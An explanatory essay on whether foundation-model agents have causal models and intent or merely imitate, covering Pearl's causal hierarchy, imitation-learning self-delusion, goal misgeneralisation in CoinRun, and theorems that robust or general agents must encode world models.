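# Do foundation-model agents have causal models and intent, or do they only imitate decision-making?

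## What the claim says and which systems it is about

A foundation-model agent is a system that carries out a task by running a large pretrained model in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program executes it, and the result goes back into the model, which proposes the next action. Such agents write and test software, search the scientific literature and operate desktop programs. According to a long-standing claim, they only imitate decision-making. On this view, training has taught them which outputs go with which inputs and which outputs earn reward, but they have no model of cause and effect, no abstractions and no intent.

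Judging the claim takes some knowledge of how developers build these systems, and of what separates a cause from a correlation.

### How developers build an agent

Most agents start from a large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the network's weights (its internal numbers) until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective as finding the weights θ that maximise the expected sum of log P_θ(x_t | x_<t), where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. The formula has no term for causes, actions or goals, and much of the case for the claim starts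 from that fact.

Developers next fine-tune the model on demonstrations. They collect instructions paired with good responses, often from experts, and train the model to produce similar responses. Then they use reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, each output gets a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human ratings. For programs and mathematical proofs, a machine can check the output, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun explains in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the rule by which an agent makes its decisions its policy, and learning means improving the policy as measured by the reward. An agent may also learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and use it to plan, but it doesn't have to.

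All of these stages change the same weights. Lin (2026) stresses this in *Six misconceptions about large language models* to correct the common picture of a neutral text predictor with a removable filter on top. The weights stay fixed after training, and the model on its own keeps no record of previous calls.

The harness is the code that turns the model into an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". Suppose a user wants to repair a program that fails a test. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools, and the model outputs a command to run the test. The harness runs the command and adds the error message to the prompt. The model then outputs an edit to a file, and the loop continues until the test passes or the budget runs out. Each call is still next-token prediction,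 but the loop as a whole implements a policy because it turns everything that has happened so far into a next action. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes the same distinction between a stateless engine that maps prompts to responses and an agent that accumulates state.

This makes "the agent" ambiguous between the model and the model plus its harness, and the two can differ a good deal. GeneGPT, a language model with access to genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a benchmark where, Lin reports, models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The ambiguity matters for causal knowledge too. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026 being a year after their 2025 paper *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*) 

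credit the bare LLM with nothing beyond correlations between prompts and responses, yet argue that causal reasoning can emerge from the interaction of agents with their environment and with each other.

### What present agents can do

The claim allows that foundation-model agents can be competent. Lin reports that PaperQA2, an agent that retrieves and synthesises scientific papers, reached 85.2% precision on expert-level questions about the literature, while PhD-level experts with full internet access and up to a week per question set reached 73.8%. Lin also reports that AlphaEvolve, which puts a language model inside an evolutionary search, was tested on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution in most and improved on several. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) describes Anthropic's Claude using a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard to fill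 in forms and to build and debug software. Newer systems have gone well beyond all of these.

A defender of the claim can accept every such result. The dispute is about whether the agent succeeded by representing what causes what and aiming at an outcome, or by some simpler method. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives model-free reinforcement learning as an example of a simpler method, in which a purely reactive system learns to behave adaptively without an explicit internal model of its surroundings.

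### Seeing, doing and imagining

Two things can be correlated even though neither causes the other. *Probabilistic Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from Jeffrey (1969). When air pressure falls below a certain level, the mercury in a barometer drops, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. Low readings and storms are correlated, meaning that learning of one changes the probability of the other, but barometers do not cause storms. Air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, and a common cause like this is called a confounder.

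An intervention sets a variable from outside. For example, someone who pushes a barometer's needle to "low" intervenes on the reading but doesn't change the weather. The notation do(X=x) means that X is set to x, rather than observed to have that value. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) expresses the barometer example as an equation in which the probability of the weather given do(reading = y) equals the probability of the weather with no intervention.

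A structural causal model represents such knowledge as a graph of which variables cause which, with an equation for each variable in terms of its causes. Let L=1 mean low pressure, B=1 a low barometer reading and S=1 a storm, and let pressure be low on one day in five. The graph has one arrow from L to B and another from L to S, and the equations are B = L and S = L. To work out the effect of an intervention on the barometer, one replaces the equation for B with the chosen value and leaves the rest alone. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) uses this same structure to show how much observing a reading can differ from setting it. A storm is certain if the barometer is observed to read low, but if the reading is forced low, the probability of a storm equals the probability of low pressure, here 0.2.

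Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened otherwise. In the small model above, questions about a high reading have a different answer at each level.

| Level | Question | In symbols | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The barometer reads high. Will there be a storm? | P(S=1 given B=0) | 0 |
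| Intervention | Someone forces the needle to high. Will there be a storm? | P(S=1 given do(B=0)) | 0.2 |
| Counterfactual | The reading was low and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the needle high? | P(S=1 had B been 0, given B=1 and S=1) | 1 |

The last answer is 1 because the low reading and the storm show that pressure was low that day, and low pressure causes a storm regardless of where the needle points.

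In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) says that answering questions at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. To see why with the barometer, consider a rival model in which low readings occur on one day in five and cause the storms. It predicts the same weather records, since readings and storms coincide in both models, but it also predicts that holding the needle high would prevent storms. No number of records can distinguish the two models, but a single storm while someone held the needle high would rule out the rival.

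This barrier applies to observational data on their own. Add causal assumptions and the data can go further. If Z is the only common cause of X and Y, Pearl shows, then P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z): compare cases that share the same value of Z, then average over how often each value occurs. (The barometer would have to stick now and then, so that the records include high readings at low pressure.)

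The distinction matters in practice for an agent because its actions are interventions. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a hypothetical dog that can see a barometer and press a button that makes the barometer read high. Once the dog presses the button, the reading no longer carries information about the air pressure. A dog that mistook the correlation between high readings and sunshine for causation would press the button to make the sun come out.

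### The claim as an argument

Set out step by step, the claim runs:

1. Training rewards an agent only for outputs that match its data or score well.
2. Correlations alone can produce such outputs.
3. So the agent has learned only correlations.
4. A causal model, abstraction and intent each require more than correlations.
5. So the agent has none of them.

The first premise fairly describes the training stages above, since none of them directly rewards the model for having an internal causal graph. The second holds for some tasks, as model-free learning shows, but how many others it covers is an open question. For example, a forecaster can predict the weather from barometer readings, but the correlation no longer helps once someone moves the needles by hand.

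For causal models, the fourth premise follows from the table. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a matching standard for neural networks, under which a model tracks a property causally only if it represents, perhaps implicitly, how that property depends on interventions. Abstraction here means treating different histories as the same situation when they leave the same possibilities open. Intent means acting to bring about an outcome, so the agent would act differently if the outcome were already secured. Causal models and intent both plausibly require more than a list of associations, but they require different things, and an agent might have one and lack the other.

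The argument fails at its third step, which infers what the agent *did* learn from what correlations *can* do. Two forecasters could train on the same weather records and learn different things. One memorises which readings come before storms, while the other works out that pressure causes both the readings and the storms. Their forecasts agree on every day in the records, so they earn the same score, and the score can't be used to tell them apart. Step 3 therefore needs further support. This could be an argument that the training data lack the information to favour the second forecaster, or that training reliably settles on the first kind of solution. It could also be direct evidence, from tests in which someone moves the barometer needle or from examining the model's internals.

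*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the related mistake of inferring that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity because its operations can also be described in simpler terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. Such a description can be true and still leave open what the operations compute. Likewise, good outputs do not establish that an agent has a causal model.

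### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that agents "only imitate" disagree about how much they are denying. In its strong form, the claim is that systems trained this way cannot acquire causal models, whatever their size, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The best-known basis for it is Pearl's argument that a system which optimises some property of observed data, with no reference to the world outside the data, stays at the level of association whatever its objective. A proof of that kind would supply what step 3 lacks. But the argument covers only systems with no such outside reference, and Pearl also says that AI planners obtain knowledge of interventions by exercising their own actions. Whether it applies to agents therefore depends largely on whether their training counts as mere observation. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, comes close to the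 strong form in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that mimicking people who have a model of the world is not a way of building one. Sutton does allow that a system working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof.

The moderate form of the claim is only that present systems lack causal models and intent. LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that almost no agentic systems "at the moment" can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He expects other designs to be able to do so. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, is more categorical, finding intention and internal representation "not present at all" in existing AI. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, deny that language model agents are agents in the normal sense, mainly because they are unstable.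 Such claims are about the systems that existed when they were made, and evidence about one generation of systems may be of little use in judging the next.

In the weak form of the claim, the structure exists but is unreliable. Alaswad and colleagues accept that LLMs internally represent the states of entities and spatial relations, but argue that no training objective forces those representations to be causally consistent. They built a game, FLUX, from rules written in plain language. Reinforcement-learning agents with direct access to the game's state won about 79% of the time, while LLMs working from text won 11%. The LLMs' errors included making invalid moves and losing track of the state. But the reinforcement-learning agents had also trained on the game itself, so the gap can't be attributed to a missing world model alone. Settling the weak form requires measuring how often, and under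 what conditions, an agent's causal knowledge is reliable.

Others reject all or much of the claim. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel replied to Sutton that LLMs have the best world models in AI to date. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argues that describing how a model was trained does not fully describe what it is. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues for the conclusion stated in its title, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) lists studies in which a model's internal activations carried information about the world and influenced its outputs. Lin takes a middle position, accepting that LLMs have rich internal representations and real competence across tasks but denying that they have unified beliefs or intentions.

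## Imitation: what an agent can learn from records of decisions and from reward

The weak step in the argument that foundation-model agents only imitate decision-making is the inference that an agent trained on data has learned only correlations. The most general support for this inference is a theorem about passive data, which a learner receives without acting on the system that produced them.

### What passive data leave open

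Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved the causal hierarchy theorem: complete knowledge at one of Pearl's three levels almost never settles every question at the level above. A learner with unlimited records of a system would know the exact probability of every combination of values. But whatever structural causal model produced those records, another would produce the same records and imply different effects of interventions. The exceptions arise in the step from interventions to counterfactuals, and a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one.

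The running example is a drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Of these, 95% develop high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Physicians give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

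| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in the physicians' records | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if someone imposed the choice on all patients | 25% | 40% |

The drug looks good in the records because 74% of the patients who got it were resistant. A learner given only data on who took it and who survived would recommend it to everyone, which is the worse of the two policies.

If a learner had the blood pressure readings and knew that physicians prescribed by blood pressure and by nothing else that affects survival, it could use Pearl's adjustment formula to get the correct 25% and 40%. But the claim about how physicians prescribed is a causal assumption that is not in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore add in a footnote that their theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference.

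*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a fixed number of bits is enough to answer observational questions, but the number needed to answer questions about interventions grows with n², where n is the size of the system. Even infinite observational data would not close this gap. These systems are worst cases built for the proof, so they show that good prediction does not guarantee knowledge of interventions, but not how often the two occur together.

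### Why text is a special case

Whether any of this applies to a language model depends on whether its training text counts as passive observation of the world. Pearl treated machine learning data that way in his 2018 argument, but he later partly changed his mind. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview by his co-author Mackenzie (2023), he said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof because he had overlooked the possibility that text would itself contain causal information.

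Pearl tested ChatGPT with a counterfactual question, the kind at the top of the causal hierarchy. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and a prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired? After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the second rifleman's shot would have been enough to kill him. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said it would need the same prompting again for a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure.

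Pearl returned to this puzzle in a later, undated interview for The Peterman Post, *Turing Award Winner*. He argued that language models don't break the hierarchy, because they learn from "assumptions-laden world models authored by you and me". A physician who writes that smoking causes cancer has already combined data with causal assumptions, and the model picks up both the conclusion and the physician's biases. Shortform's summary of *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026), a January 2026 podcast episode in which Pearl also discussed language models, describes the limitation he had in mind as an inability to discover new world models from data. In the Peterman Post interview, he proposed a test of this ability in which a system gets raw data on patients and smoking and can run some experiments, but has no access to the articles. He expects today's language models to fail it.

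However, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that data received passively are not always observational. The web is full of reports in which somebody changed something and wrote down what happened, from scientific papers to accounts of debugging a program. A reader can learn about causes from these reports without having run the experiments. For example, a note that a storm came while someone held the barometer needle high is evidence to any reader that the needle doesn't control the weather.

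Both sides now accept that text carries information about interventions and counterfactuals, but they dispute how much a model learns from it. Lampinen and colleagues attribute to Willig and others the view that language models are "causal parrots" that recite the causal facts in their training data and will not generalise beyond them. If that is right, a model should do badly on causal structures that nobody has described to it. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in experiments. Imitation also has a separate difficulty, which arises even for a model that predicts its data perfectly.

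### When an imitator treats its own choice as evidence

The simplest way to turn a predictive model into an agent is to have it predict an expert's next action and then take it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this fails when the expert knew something the model does not have access to.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

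As a predictor, the model is faultless. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = P(expert opens 1 | prize in 1) × P(prize in 1) / P(expert opens 1) = 1 × ½ / ½ = 1

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right. Now let the model choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it samples an action from its own prediction and opens box 1 half of the time. If it then updates on "box 1 was opened" exactly as before, it again becomes certain of a prize. It would have been just as certain had it picked box 2. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which carries no information about where the prize was:

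P(prize | do(open 1)) = 1 × P(prize in 1) + 0 × P(prize in 2) = ½

The location of the prize is a confounder. It caused both the choice and the outcome in the expert's records, but it has no influence on the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion. The error can occur even when the expert is fallible. If the expert picked the right box nine times in ten, the imitator would assign a probability of 0.9 to finding the prize, but the true probability would still be 1/2.

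In the two-box game, the delusion doesn't hurt the agent's performance, since no policy could do better than 1/2 without more information. It hurts performance when the agent has further decisions to make. Ortega and colleagues simulated an imitator that had modelled a noisy expert who knew which slot machine paid best. The imitator then played the machines for twenty rounds. When it treated its past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them. In one of three sample runs, it played machine 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. When it treated its choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it tried more machines, and all three sample runs ended on machine 1.

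A language model has the same problem with its own words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked about a research paper and guesses that the author is "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next words. In human writing, a confident statement that Maxwell wrote a paper is decent evidence that it is true, because the writer had probably checked. The model therefore produces text that supports the guess.

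The delusion is negligible when the agent's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, because conditioning and intervening then give nearly the same answer. This is roughly the case for a coding agent that sees the full error message. The delusion is worst when the observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more.

More data of the same kind does not help, but Ortega and colleagues prove that a different training procedure does. The agent acts, and the expert then reveals what he or she would have done in that situation. The agent learns from the expert's answer, but what happens next depends on the agent's own action. This procedure requires an expert who is available during training. A fixed archive cannot replace the expert in general, even if it contains every possible sequence of events, because once the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the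 record no longer describes what would have happened. Ortega and colleagues write that imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions.

An agent "only imitates," in a precise sense, if it predicts the expert's decisions without error but is wrong about the effects of its own actions.

### When a model misjudges who is acting

A hidden fact about the world can mislead an imitator. Douglas and colleagues found a related failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden variable is the identity of the player.

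In a three-round game, the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins with probability 1/2, whatever happens later. Every other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

Suppose a model trains on players who choose at random, and a developer then asks it for the moves of a winning player. Half of the random players open with a diamond, and a quarter of those win by playing two more, so the probability of opening with a diamond and winning is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The other half open with a heart, and half of those win, so the probability of opening with a heart and winning is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Only one in three winners opened with a diamond, so the model will open with a heart two times out of three.

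The model's prediction is exactly right for the players in the data but wrong for the model itself. After opening with a diamond, the model would always play two more, because every winner who opened that way did so. But it rates the opening by how the random players continued, and they usually spoiled it. In general, an agent of this kind is too cautious and avoids plans that need several good moves in a row.

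Retraining the model on its own games fixes this. Douglas and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an optimal one if the developer repeatedly collects games played by the current model and trains it on the winning ones, provided that the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability. In the card game, the model now always wins after opening with a diamond and wins half of the time after opening with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. The probability of a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

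Douglas and colleagues also tested both failures on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. For self-delusion they used a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had random correct settings known only to the demonstrating experts. After training on expert games, the model acted as though flipping one of those five switches put it in the right position. Training on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such, cut the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of padlocks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, as one would expect, because the retrained model still lacked the code and had only stopped acting as though its guesses were correct. A model trained without expert games opened 0.05%.

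The test for incoherence used noughts and crosses. A model trained on all 255,168 possible games and prompted to win scored 0.71 out of 1 when it moved first against a random opponent. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this score to 0.83.

These are toy settings, and Douglas and colleagues leave the extension to full-scale language models for future work. They also note that the usual methods for turning a pretrained model into an assistant include training it on its own outputs. The failures are therefore stronger evidence about a purely pretrained model run in a loop than about the agents companies now release.

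### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Self-delusion arises because the expert's reasons are missing from the record. The experiments of Lampinen and colleagues can be read as the opposite case, in which the learner sees the expert gather the necessary information.

The experiment used a small world of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. An agent first had five steps to experiment, each time setting one variable to 4 or −4 and observing the others. It was then told which variable to maximize. The training data came from an expert program that intervened on each variable in turn and then took the best action. The agent learned only by imitation. Training raised the probability it gave to the expert's actions, and it never acted during training.

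D never affected E in the training episodes, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlated. In the test episodes, D was a main influence on E. The agents ran their experiments, found the new link and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. An agent that had memorised which variables affect which would have learned in training that D is useless for moving E.

Lampinen and colleagues compared the agents' choices with four alternatives, because a cruder rule might also have done well. One repeated the experiment that had produced the highest value of the target variable. Another picked the experiment that had changed the target most, and reversed its sign if the change was downward. The third used simple correlations, and the fourth used correlations that controlled for the other variables. The agents' choices matched the optimal strategy better than they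 matched any of these alternatives. In a larger version with ten variables, of which five mattered in each episode, the agents also experimented on the right five when the combination was new to them.

Two further tests showed that the result depends on interventions and varied training. The agents did much worse when they could only watch the variables in the first phase and not set them. This agrees with the hierarchy theorem, because the method they had learned for finding causes needs interventions. The main experiment trained agents on 1,277 different graph structures. Agents trained on 428 generalised less well, and those trained on 195 overfitted and did poorly on new graphs.

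Explanations could also make up for missing experiments. In another environment, agents had to pick the odd one out among objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In one version of the training data, the rewarded object was always unique in all three features, which were therefore perfectly confounded, so agents could not learn from reward alone which one mattered. Some agents were also trained to predict a sentence explaining the reward, for instance that the object had a unique shape. In later tests where no object was unique in all three features, agents trained on explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations may be the reference to a world outside the data that Pearl said such systems lacked.

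Finally, the researchers tested a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which had been trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples of the odd-one-out game in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model then played a game in which the third mattered. It could choose experiments and use the results correctly, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It also needed good prompts, which the researchers selected by trying ten for each condition, and examples in which the expert tested the features in a fixed order.

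This is strong evidence against the strong form of the claim, and it also counts against the parrot view, at least as a general rule about passive training. A system trained only to predict what comes next learned a procedure for discovering causes and applied it to a causal link that was absent from its training data. The evidence is limited because the graphs had a handful of variables and no feedback loops, few experiments were possible, and the expert demonstrated a sound method from start to finish, while human text is far messier. Pearl could also fairly answer that the expert had already done the hard part by devising the method.

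### What acting adds

Present agents do more than imitate, because reinforcement learning also trains them on the results of their own actions. Under the right conditions, those results are interventional data. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Chang, 2026) gives these conditions in a theorem. Suppose an agent's action sets X to a value that depends only on the agent's control signal, not on X's usual causes, and leaves the rest of the system's mechanisms unchanged. Then the distribution of outcomes after the action equals P(Y | do(X=x)), because the action physically carries out the intervention that the do-notation represents. Chang's examples of suitable actions include writing to a database, running code and calling another program.

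An agent can act and still fail to meet this condition. The physicians in the drug example acted, but their records were misleading because they chose whom to treat by a symptom that correlated with resistance. An agent that acts only when circumstances are favourable will collect data with the same flaw. It can avoid this by sometimes acting at random, or by taking into account everything its choice depended on. The second option is easier when an agent learns from its own behaviour than when it imitates someone else, because its own inputs are on record.

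Pearl accepts that reinforcement learning trains machines on interventions, but told Mackenzie that it gets them only to "level one and three-fourths". He argued that a program that has played many games of chess can tell which of two moves leads to checkmate more often, but cannot infer anything from this about a third move it has never tried, or about the combined effect of two actions it has only taken separately. For that it would need a causal model. This is a fair description of a learner that only keeps a score for each action, but whether a large network trained by reinforcement learning is such a learner is part of the dispute.

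### When a wrong belief pays

Learning from reward has its own weakness, because reward depends on the outcome and not on the reasoning behind it. Chang illustrates this with a warehouse where packages fall from red shelves with probability 0.7. The actual cause is activity at the loading dock, where the red shelves stand. A red shelf far from the dock would have a probability of only 0.1. A robot that avoids red shelves and a robot that avoids the dock will both drop few packages and earn their reward. As with the two weather forecasters, training doesn't favor the correct belief when the scores are equal. Each success makes the robot that avoids red shelves more committed to its wrong model, which Chang calls "aleatoric entrenchment." The error shows up when color no longer indicates which shelves are near the dock, for example after someone repaints them.

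This is consistent with the theorem about acting. The robot's actions are real interventions, but an intervention identifies the effect only of what it sets, and putting a package on a particular shelf sets both its distance from the dock and the colour of its shelf. The robot correctly learns what happens to packages on that shelf, but not what would happen if the same shelf were blue, because neither the robot nor anyone else has varied the colour alone.

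In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far end of the level in training, and the agents became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their abilities but used them to pursue the wrong goal. The coin caused the reward, while the end of the level was only correlated with it, and in training the agents had made many interventions on their own position but none on the coin's.

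CoinRun agents were small networks trained from scratch, without any text explaining what coins are for. A foundation-model agent starts with extensive causal knowledge, so it may make different kinds of errors. Chang tested six leading language models on 1,360 written scenarios, each designed to make a correlation look like a cause. Even models built for step-by-step reasoning sometimes confused the two, though GPT-5.2, since superseded, did so at a rate of only 3.7%. Telling a model only that its answer was wrong did little to correct its most persistent errors, but feedback that identified the causal mistake corrected 53% to 59% of them.

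These figures support the view that models can persist in a mistaken causal judgement, and that criticising their reasoning works better than only telling them whether the answer is right. They don't show that reward produced the mistakes, because the models received no reward training in the study. The models answered questions about text, and the corrections came from a prepared answer key, whereas a working agent would have to rely on the results of its actions. An error rate of a few per cent on questions designed as traps is also hard to reconcile with Chang's broader proposition that no language model trained by next-word prediction on observational text can reliably work out the effects of interventions in causal structures missing from that text. The proposition assumes that the text is observational, which Lampinen and colleagues deny.

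Chang proposes that the agent keep an explicit causal graph, use it to predict the result of each action, and receive a penalty when the prediction fails, even if the task succeeded. The robot that treats red paint as the cause would be corrected the first time it put a package on a red shelf far from the dock and the package stayed there. The penalty has no effect until the agent takes an action for which the right and wrong models predict different results, so the agent also needs a reason to try such actions.

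Developers can also address this problem by varying the environment. In CoinRun, moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it, because running to the right no longer always earned the reward. The more such changes an agent has to handle, the fewer shortcuts still work. Theorems about what capable agents must have learned formalize this observation as a condition on how well an agent performs across many changes to its environment.

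## Causal models: what a capable agent's behaviour must encode

The strongest theoretical case against the claim that agents only imitate is a set of proofs that, on some tasks, an agent can perform well only if its behaviour carries enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. This holds whatever the agent's architecture or training. The imitation claim depends on correlations being enough to produce the outputs that training rewards, which is true for other tasks but not for these.

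People had long suspected this. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which is often quoted as showing that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. They proved something weaker, because, as *General agents contain world models* points out, their "model" could be a policy that takes the same action in every state. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and the agent can react to what it senses.

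### Coping with a changed environment

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved a sharper theorem about an agent that makes a single decision. The agent's environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of them, decides, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Regret is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible, and a regret bound δ is an upper limit on regret.

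Someone then changes the environment by a local intervention, which sets one variable to a chosen value or shifts it by a fixed rule, regardless of the other variables. The change can also be a mixture of interventions, as when a coin toss decides between two. The agent is told which change has occurred but cannot practise in the changed environment.

If the agent decides optimally under every such mixture, its decisions alone determine the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect its utility. If its regret is only bounded by δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The model may omit weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, and that the decision doesn't alter the variables that affect utility, as a forecast doesn't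 alter the weather. The exceptions require such finely tuned parameters that they have zero probability.

The proof works by finding mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. In the earlier barometer model, pressure is low on one day in five and low pressure always brings a storm. An agent that cannot see the weather must decide whether to close a building's shutters. Closing them costs 1, and a storm with the shutters open costs 10, so the agent should close them when the chance of a storm exceeds 0.1. An observer knows these costs but nothing about the weather. The observer tells the agent that with probability p someone will force the barometer needle low, and that otherwise someone will prevent any storm. These interventions can be imaginary. If q is the chance of a storm when someone forces the needle low, the overall chance of a storm is p × q.

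The observer raises p from zero and watches the shutters. They close when p passes 0.5, so q must be 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Forcing the needle high gives the same switching point, so the needle has no effect on storms. Forcing the pressure low moves the switching point to p = 0.1, so q is now 1. The observer has used the position of the shutters to work out that low pressure causes storms and the needle doesn't.

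Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret under such changes, so robustness and causal knowledge are equivalent in this setting. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor would need to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to match the doctor.

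None of this guarantees that training will produce a robust agent. No learner can become robust from data that do not determine the causal structure, and by the causal hierarchy theorem, passive observations alone usually do not determine it. The theorem about robust agents does make the strong form of the claim testable. If agents trained like present ones could never acquire causal models, each would perform badly under some changes to its environment, even when told exactly what had changed.

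### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Most of what foundation-model agents do falls outside that setting, because their actions change what happens next. *General agents contain world models* covers action over many steps, holding the environment fixed and varying the goal.

The environment is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a probability P_ss'(a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. These transition probabilities stay constant over time, the agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities with bounded error.

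The simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out the steps of a repair in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's policy takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action.

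Competence has two parameters, the failure rate δ and the maximum goal depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the probability of the best possible agent. At δ = 0.5 it must succeed at least half as often as the best. The theorem is that the policy of any such agent, for n greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

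|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The possible error in the encoded model shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. Even an agent that fails far more often than the best one must encode an accurate model if it maintains that success rate on deep enough goals. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or whether its preferences are rational.

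### How to read a probability off an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose a robot is at a door that sticks and opens on only 70% of pushes, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices alone.

The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. The robot can turn left first, and then the door must open on at most k of 50 pushes, or it can turn right first, and then the door must open on more than k. Either way, it must go back to the closed door after each push. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so its first move is a bet on the count. Each push takes two subgoals (get to the door and push, then obtain the required result) and the first move adds one, so the whole goal has a depth of 101.

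The observer repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number of openings in 50 pushes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these odds around the middle:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best bet | Bets open to a robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.316 | 0.684 | more | more |
| 34 | 0.431 | 0.569 | more | either |
| 35 | 0.553 | 0.447 | at most | either |
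| 36 | 0.672 | 0.328 | at most | at most |

An optimal robot bets on "more" up to k = 34 and switches at k = 35. Dividing this switching point by the 50 pushes gives 0.7.

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0, the general formula guarantees an error of at most √(0.42/100), or about 0.065. At δ = 0.5 the bound rises to about 0.092. A robot with that failure rate may take the worse bet as long as it is at least half as likely to win as the better one. The last column of the table shows that the switch must then come at 34, 35 or 36, so the estimate lies between 0.68 and 0.72. The formula gives a looser bound because it has to hold for every probability and every depth.

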